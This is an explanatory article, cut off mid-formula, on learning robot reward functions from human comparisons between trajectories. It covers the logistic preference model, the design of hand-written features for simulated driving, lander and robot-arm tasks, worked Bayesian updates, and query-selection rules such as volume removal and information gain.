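# How trajectory features shape the rewards learned from human preferences

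## Comparing trajectories to learn a reward

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning for inferring what a person wants a machine to do from their choices between examples of its behaviour. The person watches two recordings of a robot or simulated agent and picks the better one. After several choices, an algorithm fits a reward function, a formula that scores every possible behaviour, so that the behaviours the person picked tend to score higher than those they rejected. The robot then plans or trains to get a high score.

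A common test case is a small driving simulator seen from above. A person watches two clips and is asked which they prefer. In both, an orange car starts from the same spot, and a nearby white car starts in the same place and moves in the same way, so the clips differ only in what the orange car does. For example, the orange car might keep its speed up and pass close to the white car in clip A, but slow down and leave a wide gap in clip B.

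Each clip shows a trajectory, the sequence of states an agent passes through and actions it takes in one run. Here the states are the cars' positions, headings and speeds, and the actions are steering and acceleration. Some methods show the person only a short piece of a trajectory, called a segment. A query is one question put to the person, usually which of two trajectories they prefer.

For each trajectory, the algorithm computes a few numbers called features, and it works from these rather than from the pictures. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes the driving task with four features, covering the car's position relative to the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles. These features are hand-written, meaning that a designer fixed their formulas before anybody answered a query. The next section gives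 the formulas. The algorithm has to learn each feature's weight, a number for how much the feature counts for this person and in which direction.

Write ξ for a trajectory, φ(ξ) for its list of features and w for the list of weights. The reward, which is the score the trajectory is assumed to have for the person, is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … 

With two features and some invented numbers, the two clips might look like this.

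| Feature | Clip A | Clip B | A minus B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Closeness to the other car | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

This person likes speed but dislikes close passes more strongly. Clip A gets 0.45 for speed and loses 0.48 for closeness, for a total of −0.03. Clip B gets 0.30 and loses 0.08, for a total of 0.22, so it is better by 0.25.

### From rewards to answers

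Only the fourth column of the table is needed, because the difference between the two rewards, w·φ(A) − w·φ(B), equals w·ψ, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference. The person should pick A if w·ψ is positive and B if it is negative.

People are not that reliable, particularly when two clips are nearly as good as each other. So the algorithm needs a preference model, an assumed formula that turns a reward function into the probability of each answer. Nearly all of this literature uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

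P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives the logistic form, which is the more convenient one when the reward is linear:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability of picking either trajectory is one half. If the rewards differ by 1, the probability of picking the one with the higher reward is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. In the example w·ψ is −0.25, so the model predicts that this person will pick A 44% of the time, even though their own reward for B is higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

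The formula implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference between the clips grows, but a real person sometimes presses the wrong key even on an easy question. Christiano's team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any answer from rising above 95%. Many papers omit this assumption.

### Why only relative reward can be learned

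Comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory leaves the differences between trajectories unchanged, so the person's answers stay the same too. For instance, we can't tell from a comparison whether the person thinks both clips show good driving or both show dreadful driving.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which clip is better. Bıyık and Sadigh give this as the reason for restricting the weights to length 1 or less, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared weights (0.94 in the example). Without a limit, the algorithm would also search through ever larger weights that express the same preferences. The restriction doesn't affect behaviour, because a car that maximises twice the reward drives exactly as before. Behaviour depends on the direction of w, which means the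 signs of the weights and their sizes relative to one another.

This argument is exact for a person who always picks the better clip, but only approximate for the logistic model. Doubling the weights in the example lowers the predicted chance of picking A from 44% to 38%, because the preferences are the same but the person is now more consistent. So the length of w also measures how reliably someone answers. Some versions of the model use a separate number for reliability, like the temperature coefficient in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), but then the answers can determine only the combination of that number and the length of w.

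The units an experiment's designer chooses for the features affect the rate of human error built into the model, even if the designer doesn't intend this. If w has length at most 1, then w·ψ can't exceed the length of ψ, which is 0.58 in the example. The model therefore can't give either clip more than a 64% chance of being chosen, so it will fit even a person who always picks B as if they were partly guessing. Multiplying both features by ten raises this limit above 99%.

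Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that if two reward functions induce exactly the same preferences over trajectories, no amount of preference data can tell them apart. For example, a person's judgment of a whole clip reveals something about its total reward, but many different moment-by-moment rewards add up to the same total. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes this limitation in current methods. Skalse's team argue that such ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This condition needs to be checked, since it can hold in one environment and fail in another.

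### Why ask for comparisons, and why use features

An alternative to comparing trajectories is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from a person's demonstrations of the task. It works badly when the person can't do the task well with the controls they have. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), which people cannot coordinate all at once. People can demonstrate how they drive, but they may want to be driven differently.

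Another alternative is to ask for a score, such as the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10. The usual objection is that people do not give scores reliably, but the evidence for this is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Christiano's team noticed while collecting answers that people found it much easier to be consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores, but their experiment did not test this. It replaced the person with a program that supplied the true total reward of each segment. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from those totals, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. The experiment shows that even perfectly accurate scores can be hard for the algorithm to learn from.

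Comparisons are quick to answer. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds on the average query. But each answer picks one of two options and so carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows what to do at every moment. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a study of driving style, also describes comparisons as much easier for users but far less informative.

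Because each answer carries so little information, features help by reducing how much there is to learn. Four features mean four unknown weights, but only the direction of w affects behaviour, so there are effectively three unknowns. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the reward is linear in p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough in the best case. The same paper notes that in practice people usually don't know whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to choose, so real datasets need to be considerably larger.

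Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people answer 150 queries on the driving task and on Tosser, in which a simulated robot throws a ball towards baskets. With four features for each task, about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable convergence on Tosser. The driving figure comes from a scenario with the speed fixed, where the system chose only the steering. Christiano's team used no hand-written features and instead trained a neural network to compute the reward from what the agent observes. They used 700 human answers for most of their simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. The difference is in the expected direction, but the ratio of 70 to 700 doesn't measure the benefit of features, because the tasks are different and the Atari games are far more complicated. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that the simple form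 is used because the method keeps track of a whole probability distribution over possible weights, which becomes difficult in practice when there are many of them.

Researchers use a linear reward mostly because they have a limited number of answers to learn from. Few people in the field seem to believe that human preferences really are weighted sums of four numbers.

### The two lines of work from 2017

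Much of the later work builds on two papers that appeared within weeks of each other in the summer of 2017. Akrour and colleagues had already learned from comparisons in 2012, in small problems and with a reward that was linear in hand-coded features.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, kept the linear reward and focused on choosing informative queries. Their program generated each pair of trajectories from scratch, within the limits of the car's physics, and tried to find the pair for which the person's answer would rule out the most candidate weights. In simulated driving, the method found the right weights faster than versions that did not choose queries actively or that picked them from a ready-made set.

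Christiano's team chose not to write features, though this meant they needed more answers from people. Their segments lasted one or two seconds and generally began from different states, so a person might have to compare a car on a bend with a car on a straight. The approach let them train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 queries and less than an hour of human time. It is hard to see what formula a designer would write for that behaviour.

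Both lines of work are still active. *CRED* (2026) uses the 2017 loop almost unchanged. The robot describes trajectories by their features, keeps a belief about the feature weights, and asks the person which trajectory they prefer, but it now also chooses the environment. *Robometer* (2026) uses trajectory comparisons to build general-purpose reward models for robots. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model designs the features instead of a person.

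### Values, answers and features

The mathematics above treats w as "what the person wants". This is true only if what the person values, what the person says, and what the features can express all agree, and each can differ from the others.

People's answers can differ from their values in ways that random noise doesn't capture. Two of the ten drivers in Bıyık and Sadigh's study ended up with unusual weights on avoiding collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other mistook some of the collisions on the screen for near misses, and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. That second driver may well object to crashes as much as anyone. The logistic model can't account for this kind of mistake because it treats errors as random slips that average out over many queries, while somebody who misreads a collision will misread it the same way each time. Clips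 can also hide things that matter. Christiano's team removed the penalty for large motor forces from their simulated tasks because a person watching a clip can't see the forces. Researchers also disagree about whether people comparing two short segments judge the reward collected in them or the quality of the decisions, which a later section discusses.

The features also limit which rewards can be learned. If a passenger hates jerky steering but none of the four driving features measures smoothness, no choice of weights can represent that dislike. Sadigh notes more generally that the learning method may never converge to the true reward if that reward is not a linear combination of the features, or if the designers left a feature out. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, found that adding one learned feature to the hand-written ones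 in a driving task improved the prediction of people's choices, which suggests that the original set was missing something. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) includes a diagram of this problem, in which the learner observes only the trajectories and the stated preferences, while the true reward can depend on features it never observes and the stated preferences also depend on the person's errors.

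The three are hard to separate after the fact, as the driving task shows. In Sadigh's user study, each person answered ten queries, which adjusted a common set of starting weights, and most people ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributed this to the limitations of the features and the simulator. A year later, Bıyık and Sadigh found much the same agreement with 150 queries per person, but attributed it to the task, which they thought mainly captures natural driving. The learned weights would look the same whether people want roughly the same thing from a car or want different things that can't be distinguished using four or five numbers.

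## Writing features for the standard simulated tasks

Researchers who learn rewards from comparisons mostly test their methods on the same few simulated tasks. The driving simulator from the previous section is called Driver. Lunar Lander, Mountain Car and Swimmer come from Gym, a library of reinforcement learning environments that OpenAI released. The Fetch tasks use a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm. The features vary much more between papers than the tasks do, so the weights learned for Lunar Lander in two papers may apply to different features.

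The table below draws on several related papers. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019), people first demonstrated a task and then answered comparison questions about it. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık et al., 2021), people ranked several trajectories, including ones in which a robot puts a banana on a shelf. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) extends the 2018 paper by Bıyık and Sadigh.

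| Task | What the agent does | Features | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Drives along a three-lane road near another car | Closeness to a lane centre, speed, heading, closeness to the other car | Bıyık and Sadigh; Palan and colleagues; Katz and colleagues |
| Driver, extended | The same | Those four, plus closest approach, smoothness, distance travelled, and whether the car ends in the left, middle or right lane | Bıyık |
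| Lunar Lander | Fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad | Final heading angle, final distance to the pad, total rotation, path length, final vertical speed, flight duration | Bıyık and Sadigh |
| Lunar Lander | The same | Average distance to the pad, angle, velocity, final distance to the pad | Palan and colleagues |
| Mountain Car | Rocks a weak car back and forth until it can climb to a flag | Furthest point forwards, furthest point backwards, time to reach the flag | Bıyık and Sadigh |
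| Swimmer | Wriggles a jointed body through fluid | Horizontal displacement, vertical displacement, total distance travelled | Bıyık and Sadigh |
| Tosser | Throws an object towards two baskets | Furthest forward distance, maximum height, number of flips, final closeness to the nearest basket | Bıyık |
| Fetch Reach | Reaches for a target, keeping the arm low and clear of a box | Average distance to the target, to the table and to the box | Palan and colleagues |
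| Fetch Reach | The same | Those three, plus final distance to the target | Biyik and colleagues |
| Banana shelving | Puts a banana on one of three shelves | Thirteen features covering the shelf, speed, grasp, placement and whether anything fell | Bıyık |

Bıyık and Sadigh also tested on a linear dynamical system with no task. They set its matrices so that the output equals the input, which lets the algorithm choose the feature values directly. This is a good way to check inference code without involving physics, but a good result doesn't show whether a set of features suits people.

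The 2024 version dropped Mountain Car and shortened the runs in the remaining tasks. A program that builds a pair of trajectories from scratch has to choose every control input at every step of both, so the search gets harder as the runs get longer. Shorter runs can also change what a feature measures. If a run stops while the lander is still in the air, the final vertical speed is the lander's speed at that moment rather than at landing.

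### What a feature set can express

Suppose someone cares only that the spacecraft lands softly. The six Lunar Lander features of 2018 include the final vertical speed, so one weight captures this preference. Palan's team had only the velocity accumulated over the flight. A craft that dives and then brakes to a soft landing can have the same accumulated velocity as one that drifts down slowly and then drops to a hard landing.

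The four-feature set is better, however, for somebody who wants the craft to stay upright all the way down, because it includes the accumulated angle. The six-feature set has only the final angle and the total rotation. A craft that leans over by 30° and straightens up immediately has rotated by 60° in total, the same as one that stays tilted for most of the flight and straightens up just before landing. If the two flights match on the other features, no choice of weights on the six features can give them different rewards.

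Bıyık's thesis has a third set for the same task, with eight features. One is whether the craft landed on the pad without its body touching the ground, which neither earlier set recorded. The thesis lists the features twice and the lists don't quite match, so anyone reusing this set should check it first. The text includes the clean landing, but the table of values for a sample flight omits it and gives both a mean angle and a total angle.

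A feature can sometimes stand in for one the designer didn't write. The Tosser features include the distance to the *nearest* basket, so they don't identify which basket the object landed near. Yet the learned weights distinguished people who preferred the green basket from the three who preferred the red one, because the green basket is further away and preferring it looks like preferring long throws. Some people even preferred a long throw that missed everything to one that landed in the red basket, since it was at least an attempt at the green one. The substitution depends on where the baskets are, so if they were swapped, a robot using the old weights would throw to the wrong one.

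The 2024 paper reports that participants could choose either basket in Tosser but were told to drive safely and efficiently in Driver. This shared goal is another possible reason the drivers' weights were so similar, besides the limits of the features and the nature of the task.

### The Driver formulas for a single moment

Bıyık gives formulas for the four Driver features. Each feature is the average of a value computed at every moment of the trajectory. In the formulas, d is the distance to the nearest lane centre, v is the speed, θ is the angle between the car and the road, and Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise distances to the other car. The lane centres are at x = −0.17, 0 and 0.17, and distances are in the simulator's own units.

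Suppose a car is at x = 0.05, moving straight up the road (a heading of 90°) at speed 0.8. The other car is at x = 0.17 and 0.1 ahead, so d = 0.05, θ = 0, Δx = 0.12 and Δy = 0.1. In the table, the speed and collision terms have minus signs, as in Katz and colleagues' version, so that a higher value is always better.

| Feature | Formula | Value here | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | exp(−30d²) | 0.93 | 1 at a lane centre, 0.81 halfway between two |
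| Speed | −(v − 1)² | −0.04 | 0 at speed 1, −1 when stationary |
| Heading | cos θ | 1 | 0 when the car points across the road |
| Collision | −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)) | −0.88 | −0.82 side by side in neighbouring lanes, −1 in exactly the same spot |

The collision value needs the most arithmetic. Here 7 × 0.12² is 0.101 and 3 × 0.1² is 0.030, and exp(−0.131) is 0.88.

A car overtaking normally in the next lane gets a value of −0.82 as it draws level, so a value of −0.88 doesn't necessarily mean a near-crash. The worst possible value, for two cars on top of each other, is −1, which is only 0.18 lower than the value for an ordinary overtake. The formula therefore measures closeness in general much more than it measures crashing.

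The lane feature is also coarse. Its value is 1 for a car in the middle of a lane and 0.81 for a car straddling two lanes. It falls much further only when the car leaves the road, for example to 0.42 at a full lane's width outside the last lane centre, so it mainly measures whether the car stays on the road. It also doesn't distinguish between the three lanes, so a person can't express a preference for the left lane until the designer adds something like the final-lane features of the extended version.

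The heading feature is useful because the speed formula uses only the size of v, so a car can score highly on speed without making progress along the road. Palan's team mention a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to spin rapidly in circles. A positive weight on heading discourages this, because the average of cos θ is about zero for a car that spins steadily.

### From moments to whole trajectories

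A designer has to decide how to turn values at single moments into one number for the whole run. The Driver features are averages of these values. Other features, such as the maximum height in Tosser or the final distance in Lunar Lander, describe the run as a whole.

Averaging a feature over a run hides short events. If one car follows another at a distance of 0.3 for an entire run, the collision formula gives a constant 0.76, ignoring the minus sign, so the average is the same. A second car stays far away except for a tenth of the run, when it drives straight through the other car. Its average is only about 0.1. With these features, any weights that penalise closeness will penalise the tailgating car far more than the car that crashed.

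The remedy is to add a feature for the worst moment, such as the closest approach in the extended Driver set. It is easy to confuse the maximum with the minimum here, because if a formula gives larger values when cars are closer together, the minimum distance corresponds to the formula's maximum over the run.

The choice between summing and averaging a feature over a run matters when runs have different lengths. A lander that hovers at distance 0.5 from the pad for 200 steps has twice the summed distance of one that hovers there for 100 steps, but the same average. A reward based on the sum therefore depends on how long the run lasts, even if the designer didn't intend that. If all runs have the same length, sums and averages differ only by a constant factor.

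Palan and colleagues define every feature as a sum over the steps of the run, but their list for Lunar Lander includes the final distance to the pad. The final distance equals the starting distance plus the change in distance at each step, and each change depends only on the current state and action. When both trajectories in a query start from the same state, the starting distance cancels out, so the sum of the changes gives the same comparisons as the final distance.

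The same method doesn't work for the maximum height. Rising another centimetre increases the maximum only if the object passes its previous highest point, and its current position and velocity don't contain that height. The designer would have to add the maximum height so far to the state. A planner that scores complete trajectories doesn't need this addition, but many reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a reward that depends on the current state and action.

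If a feature of a complete run depends on an event, it also needs a rule for runs in which the event never happens. In Mountain Car, for example, the time to reach the flag has no natural value for a car that never gets there. Using the length of the run would give a car that nearly reached the flag the same value as one that never moved.

### Distances and curves

A designer could use the distance d from a robot's gripper to an obstacle as a feature, or a nonlinear function of it. Palan's team describe their Fetch features simply as average distances. For the same task, Bıyık uses the average of exp(−d), which is 1 at zero distance and falls towards zero as the gripper moves away.

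With the plain distance, every extra centimetre counts the same, however far away the obstacle already is. With exp(−d), moving from d = 0 to d = 0.1 changes the feature by 0.095, while moving from d = 1 to d = 1.1 changes it by 0.035. Tosser uses exp(−3d) for the distance to the basket, which falls off much faster. The same two moves change it by 0.26 and 0.013, so the feature varies a lot among near misses and hardly at all among bad ones.

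This choice may have contributed to a failure in Palan's user study, where some robots learned from demonstrations alone. Several of them gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that they didn't try to reach the target in a test layout with the obstacle closer to the robot. If a feature keeps rising with distance, a robot can always gain by retreating further. A feature that levels off at a safe margin would remove that incentive. Palan's team thought that more careful features and more varied training layouts would probably have helped, but they did not test the features separately. The robots that also learned from comparisons had much less trouble.

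A curved feature can also fix a target in advance. The speed formula in Driver is best at v = 1, so no weight on it can represent a passenger who prefers to travel at 0.7. A negative weight would make 1 the worst speed. The designer could replace this feature with two, the average of v and the average of v². Weights of 2 and −1 give a best speed of 1, and weights of 1.4 and −1 give a best speed of 0.7. The person's answers would then determine the target, but there would be one more weight to learn.

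The banana task scales speed, grasp point and placement to lie between 0 and 1, and for each such quantity y it includes both y and y(1 − y) as features. The second feature is zero at both ends of the range and largest in the middle. If the two features have weights a and b, with b positive, the reward is highest at y = ½ + a/(2b), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. For example, a = −0.2 and b = 0.5 describe someone who prefers a speed of 0.3. Another feature is 1 − (y_grasp − y_width)², which is highest when the grasp point on the banana matches the banana's position across the shelf. A reward that is linear in its features can therefore represent fairly complicated preferences, provided that the designer thinks of them in advance.

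The feature also depends on whether the designer averages before or after applying a nonlinear function. A car that alternates between speeds 0.6 and 1.4 has an average speed of 1. If the designer averages the speed first and then applies (v − 1)², the feature is 0, the same as for a car that always drives at speed 1. Driver averages (v − 1)² instead, which gives 0.16 because it also counts the fluctuations.

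### Sign and scale

A weight can correct the sign of a feature. Bıyık's thesis has no minus signs in front of the speed and collision formulas, so a normal driver gets negative weights for these two features and positive weights for the other two. This is harmless as long as the learner can use weights of either sign and readers remember the convention when they interpret the results.

Katz and colleagues allow only non-negative weights. This is a sensible way to use prior knowledge, since hardly anyone wants a car to collide, but it requires every feature to be defined so that higher values are better. The lane term printed in their paper rises as the car leaves the lane centre, and it barely varies. If an experimenter used it as printed, any positive weight would reward drifting, so the best possible weight for someone who wants the car to keep to its lane would be zero.

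This is probably an error in the table rather than in the experiment, because Bıyık co-wrote the paper and the formula in the thesis is highest at the lane centre. The companion code, sisl's *FeatureLearningPrefs*, is public, so anyone reproducing the study should evaluate the lane feature at x = 0 and x = 0.085 before collecting any answers. It is also worth checking every feature in a new experiment by computing it for an obviously good trajectory and an obviously bad one, which takes a few minutes.

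A weight can also correct the scale of a feature, because dividing a feature by ten and multiplying its weight by ten leaves the reward unchanged. In the worked example, going from a lane centre to halfway between two lanes changes the lane value by 0.19, and going from speed 1 to a standstill changes the speed value by 1. If someone dislikes both changes equally, their lane weight has to be about five times their speed weight. A reader looking only at the weights might conclude that this person cares mostly about lanes.

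The extended Driver set divides its features by constants to make them more comparable:

| Feature | Divisor | Effect of one raw unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 0.153 | 6.5 |
| Speed | 0.422 | 2.4 |
| Heading | 0.061 | 16.4 |
| Average closeness to the other car | 0.153 | 6.6 |

The thesis prints these divisors to eight decimal places, which suggests that they were computed from a sample of trajectories. If heading and speed get equal weights after scaling, a unit of heading counts about seven times as much as a unit of speed. Recomputing the divisors from different trajectories changes them, and the old weights then no longer describe the same preferences.

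Scale matters even though a weight can undo it, partly because the length of w is limited, as the previous section discussed. These methods also usually start by treating all weight vectors within that limit as equally likely, which is neutral for only one choice of units. With the divisors above, it amounts to an initial guess that heading matters more than speed per raw unit. Only enough answers can overcome this guess. Scale also affects the usual score for a learned reward, as a later section explains.

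Bıyık also scaled and centred the Lunar Lander features. Centring subtracts the average, which doesn't affect comparisons. Scaling doesn't protect against extreme trajectories. In the thesis's sample flight, the scaled distance to the pad is 5.42 and the scaled total rotation is 0.26. If a person compared this flight with a typical one, distance would matter far more than rotation unless their weights strongly favoured rotation.

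A weight can change only a feature's sign or scale. It can't change the target speed or how quickly exp(−3d) falls off, recover a brief crash hidden by averaging, or make up for something that no feature measures. Designers who are short of time should focus on these parts of the feature design.

### How many features

The obvious response is to write more features. The extended Driver set has ten instead of four, including one for smoothness, so the learned reward can reflect the preference of the passenger from the previous section who hates jerky steering.

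Adding features means more weights to learn. Bıyık and colleagues used 60 queries for most of their simulated tasks but 90 for Lunar Lander, because its larger number of features made learning harder. Bıyık used three Fetch features in one set of experiments and added the gripper's speed in another to make the problem more difficult. The experimenter's choice of features therefore partly determines how hard a benchmark is, and a method that needs few queries with three features may need many more with ten.

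Some additional features are partly redundant. In the banana task, three features record the chosen shelf, with a 1 for that shelf and 0 for the others. Because they always add up to 1, adding the same amount to all three weights changes every trajectory's reward equally, so no preference between trajectories can reveal the change. The data can show that someone prefers the top shelf to the bottom one by 0.4, but not whether the weights are 0.4 and 0 or 0.2 and −0.2. Dropping one of the three features and measuring the others relative to it would be simpler.

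Myers and colleagues chose this example because people can disagree about the shelves for good reasons. The middle shelf is for fruit but is already full, the top shelf is for cooked meals and has some space, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. A single feature for shelf height would have forced the middle shelf to rank between the other two in everybody's preferences.

### Comparison with built-in rewards

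Gym's environments come with their own rewards, which can differ from those a researcher's features can express. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, the built-in reward is 100 for reaching the flag, minus a small penalty at each step that grows with the square of the engine force. The three features of Bıyık and Sadigh can't reproduce this reward because they have no measure of effort. They do include the time taken and how far the car backs up the opposite slope, neither of which the built-in reward counts directly. Neither the features nor the built-in reward includes the speed on arrival, so neither helps someone who wants the car to reach the flag gently.

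Lunar Lander's built-in reward is more elaborate. It increases as the lander gets closer to the pad, slows down and levels out, with bonuses for touching the ground with its legs and coming to rest. It decreases when the lander uses its engines or crashes. The six features used in 2018 overlap with this reward but leave out engine use and crashes. In the eight-feature set, Bıyık included Gym's reward as a feature, so a positive weight on it and zero weights on the other features recover the original task.

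Some reasonable preferences still fall outside all of these sets. For example, someone might want the craft to stay well above the surrounding hills until it is over the pad. The built-in reward credits step-to-step changes in distance, speed and tilt, which add up over a flight to the difference between the end and the start. Clearance above the hills doesn't affect the reward unless the craft hits one. Path length and total rotation don't capture clearance either.

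A built-in reward may leave things out on purpose. The Farama Foundation's documentation for highway-env, another driving simulator, gives a reward with just two terms:

R = a(v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b·collision

Here v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest speeds, and a and b are constants. There is no term for keeping a safe distance. According to the documentation, the agent should learn to keep its distance anyway, because the car in front could brake at any time.

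This reasoning works for training a competent driver, but not for learning what a particular passenger wants. Two passengers may both want to avoid collisions but disagree about how close is comfortable. The designer has to include distance as a feature to learn that difference, even though a good driver would keep some distance without that feature. For preference learning, the designer should consider what people are likely to disagree about as well as what the task requires.

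### Robot arms on a tabletop

Recent work has moved towards household scenes, where the features are mostly distances to objects. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a seven-jointed Jaco arm that carries a coffee cup over a table. Four features matter for the task: the horizontal distance to a laptop, the horizontal distance to a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. In a second scene, the arm carries a utensil, and the features are the horizontal distances to a stove and a person, how directly the utensil points at the person, and how far it stays below an overhead rack.

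Both scenes also contain four objects that don't affect the true reward, such as an apple and a fork in the coffee scene. The features for these objects are distractors, and a later section covers how well the learner can ignore them. The Driver and Lunar Lander feature sets have no deliberate distractors, so in this respect those tasks are easier than tasks in a real kitchen.

Using horizontal distance to the laptop assumes that the danger is a spill. That is sensible for coffee, since a cup held high above a laptop can still spill on it. It would be a poor choice if the only concern were the arm knocking the laptop over, because passing half a metre directly above it would count as distance zero.

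The feature for the cup is the projection of the gripper's vertical axis onto the world's vertical axis, which is the cosine of the tilt angle. It is 1 for an upright cup, 0.98 at a tilt of 10° and 0 when the cup lies on its side. Merker and colleagues sum each feature over the 21 points of a trajectory. Laying the cup on its side at one point and keeping it upright at the other 20 therefore lowers the sum by 1, and so does tilting it by about 18° at all 21 points. A half-full cup would spill in the first case but might not in the second. To distinguish the two, the designer could add the largest tilt during the trajectory as a fifth feature.

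## Inferring feature weights and choosing which trajectories to compare

Once a designer has fixed the features, the weights are the only unknown. Methods with a linear reward usually learn them in a loop, keeping a probability for every weight vector that could still be right:

1. Start from a prior, the probabilities that the experimenter assumes before anyone answers. Bıyık and Sadigh treat all weight vectors of length 1 or less as equally likely.
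2. Pick two trajectories and compute their feature difference ψ.
3. Show them to the person and record the choice.
4. Multiply the probability of each weight vector by the chance, under the logistic preference model, that someone with those weights would give this answer. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the new probabilities are the posterior.
5. Go back to step 2 with the posterior as the new prior.

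At the end, the average weight vector under the posterior serves as the learned weights.

### One update by hand

This example uses two features, speed and distance from the other car, with higher values better for both. To keep the arithmetic short, it allows only three candidates: someone who cares only about speed, only about distance, or about both equally. Clip A is faster than the other clip by 0.8 but keeps 0.6 less distance, so the feature difference is ψ = (0.8, −0.6). The person picks A.

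| Weights | Prior | w·ψ | Chance of picking A | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.230 | 0.44 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.178 | 0.34 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | −0.60 | 0.35 | 0.118 | 0.22 |

The products add up to 0.526, and dividing each one by that total gives the posterior.

A single answer doesn't rule out any candidate. The candidate who cares only about distance still has a probability of 0.22, because the model allows for mistakes and such a person would pick A 35% of the time. The average weights move from (0.57, 0.57) to (0.67, 0.46). The update is this small partly because of the units used for the features. If both features were ten times as large and the candidates stayed the same, the same choice would give the candidates probabilities of 0.55, 0.44 and 0.001.

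If the experimenter repeats the question and the person picks A again, the posterior becomes 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The formula counts the second answer as new evidence, even if the person is only repeating the first from memory.

### Sampling the posterior

Real weights vary continuously, and a grid with 100 values per weight would have 100 million points for four features and 10¹⁶ for eight. Bıyık and Sadigh instead draw 1,000 weight vectors from the posterior with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. The algorithm starts at one weight vector and repeatedly proposes a random step to a nearby one. It always takes the step if the new vector is more probable, and otherwise takes it with a probability equal to the new vector's posterior probability divided by the current one's. Because this rule uses only the ratio, the program can skip the rescaling in step 4. In the long run, the algorithm visits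 each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is called "adaptive" because it adjusts its steps to the spread of the samples so far.

To make sampling faster, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic formula with min(1, exp(w·ψ)) when the answer is A, and min(1, exp(−w·ψ)) when it is B. Every candidate that agrees with the answer gets a likelihood of 1, however narrowly it agrees. In the example, the posterior would be 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, so the answer would no longer separate the person who cares only about speed from the one who cares about both. An answer can still separate two candidates if at least one of them disagrees with it. If the person had picked B, for instance, the speed-only candidate would have got a likelihood of 0.45 and the one who cares about both would have got 0.87.

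### Volume removal and information gain

When trajectory pairs are chosen at random, many of the answers add little information because the posterior over feature weights already predicts them. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable, so methods that select queries look for the best single query at each step.

Sadigh and colleagues did this in 2017 with a rule called volume removal. When the person picks A, step 4 multiplies each candidate's probability by P(A | w), so before rescaling the total shrinks by the average of 1 − P(A | w). The rule looks for the pair that removes the most probability even if the less helpful answer comes back:

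maximise min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

Here E is the average over the current weight samples. The example pair removes 0.47 if the person picks A and 0.53 if they pick B, so its score is the smaller value, 0.47.

Under the logistic model, the two quantities always add up to 1, so no pair can score more than 0.5. Two identical trajectories score 0.5, because every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same trajectory twice is always an optimal query under this rule, although the answer reveals nothing. They think volume removal worked in earlier studies only because the search over trajectories was imperfect and tended to stop at other, more useful pairs.

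Pairs that are almost identical have nearly the same problem. In an example from the same paper, a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 m/s, and volume removal selects 4.9 and 5.1 m/s for the person to compare. The answer would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, comparing 3 and 7 m/s would split the range at the same point and be much easier.

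The 2019 paper recommends information gain instead. This is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, and it equals

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

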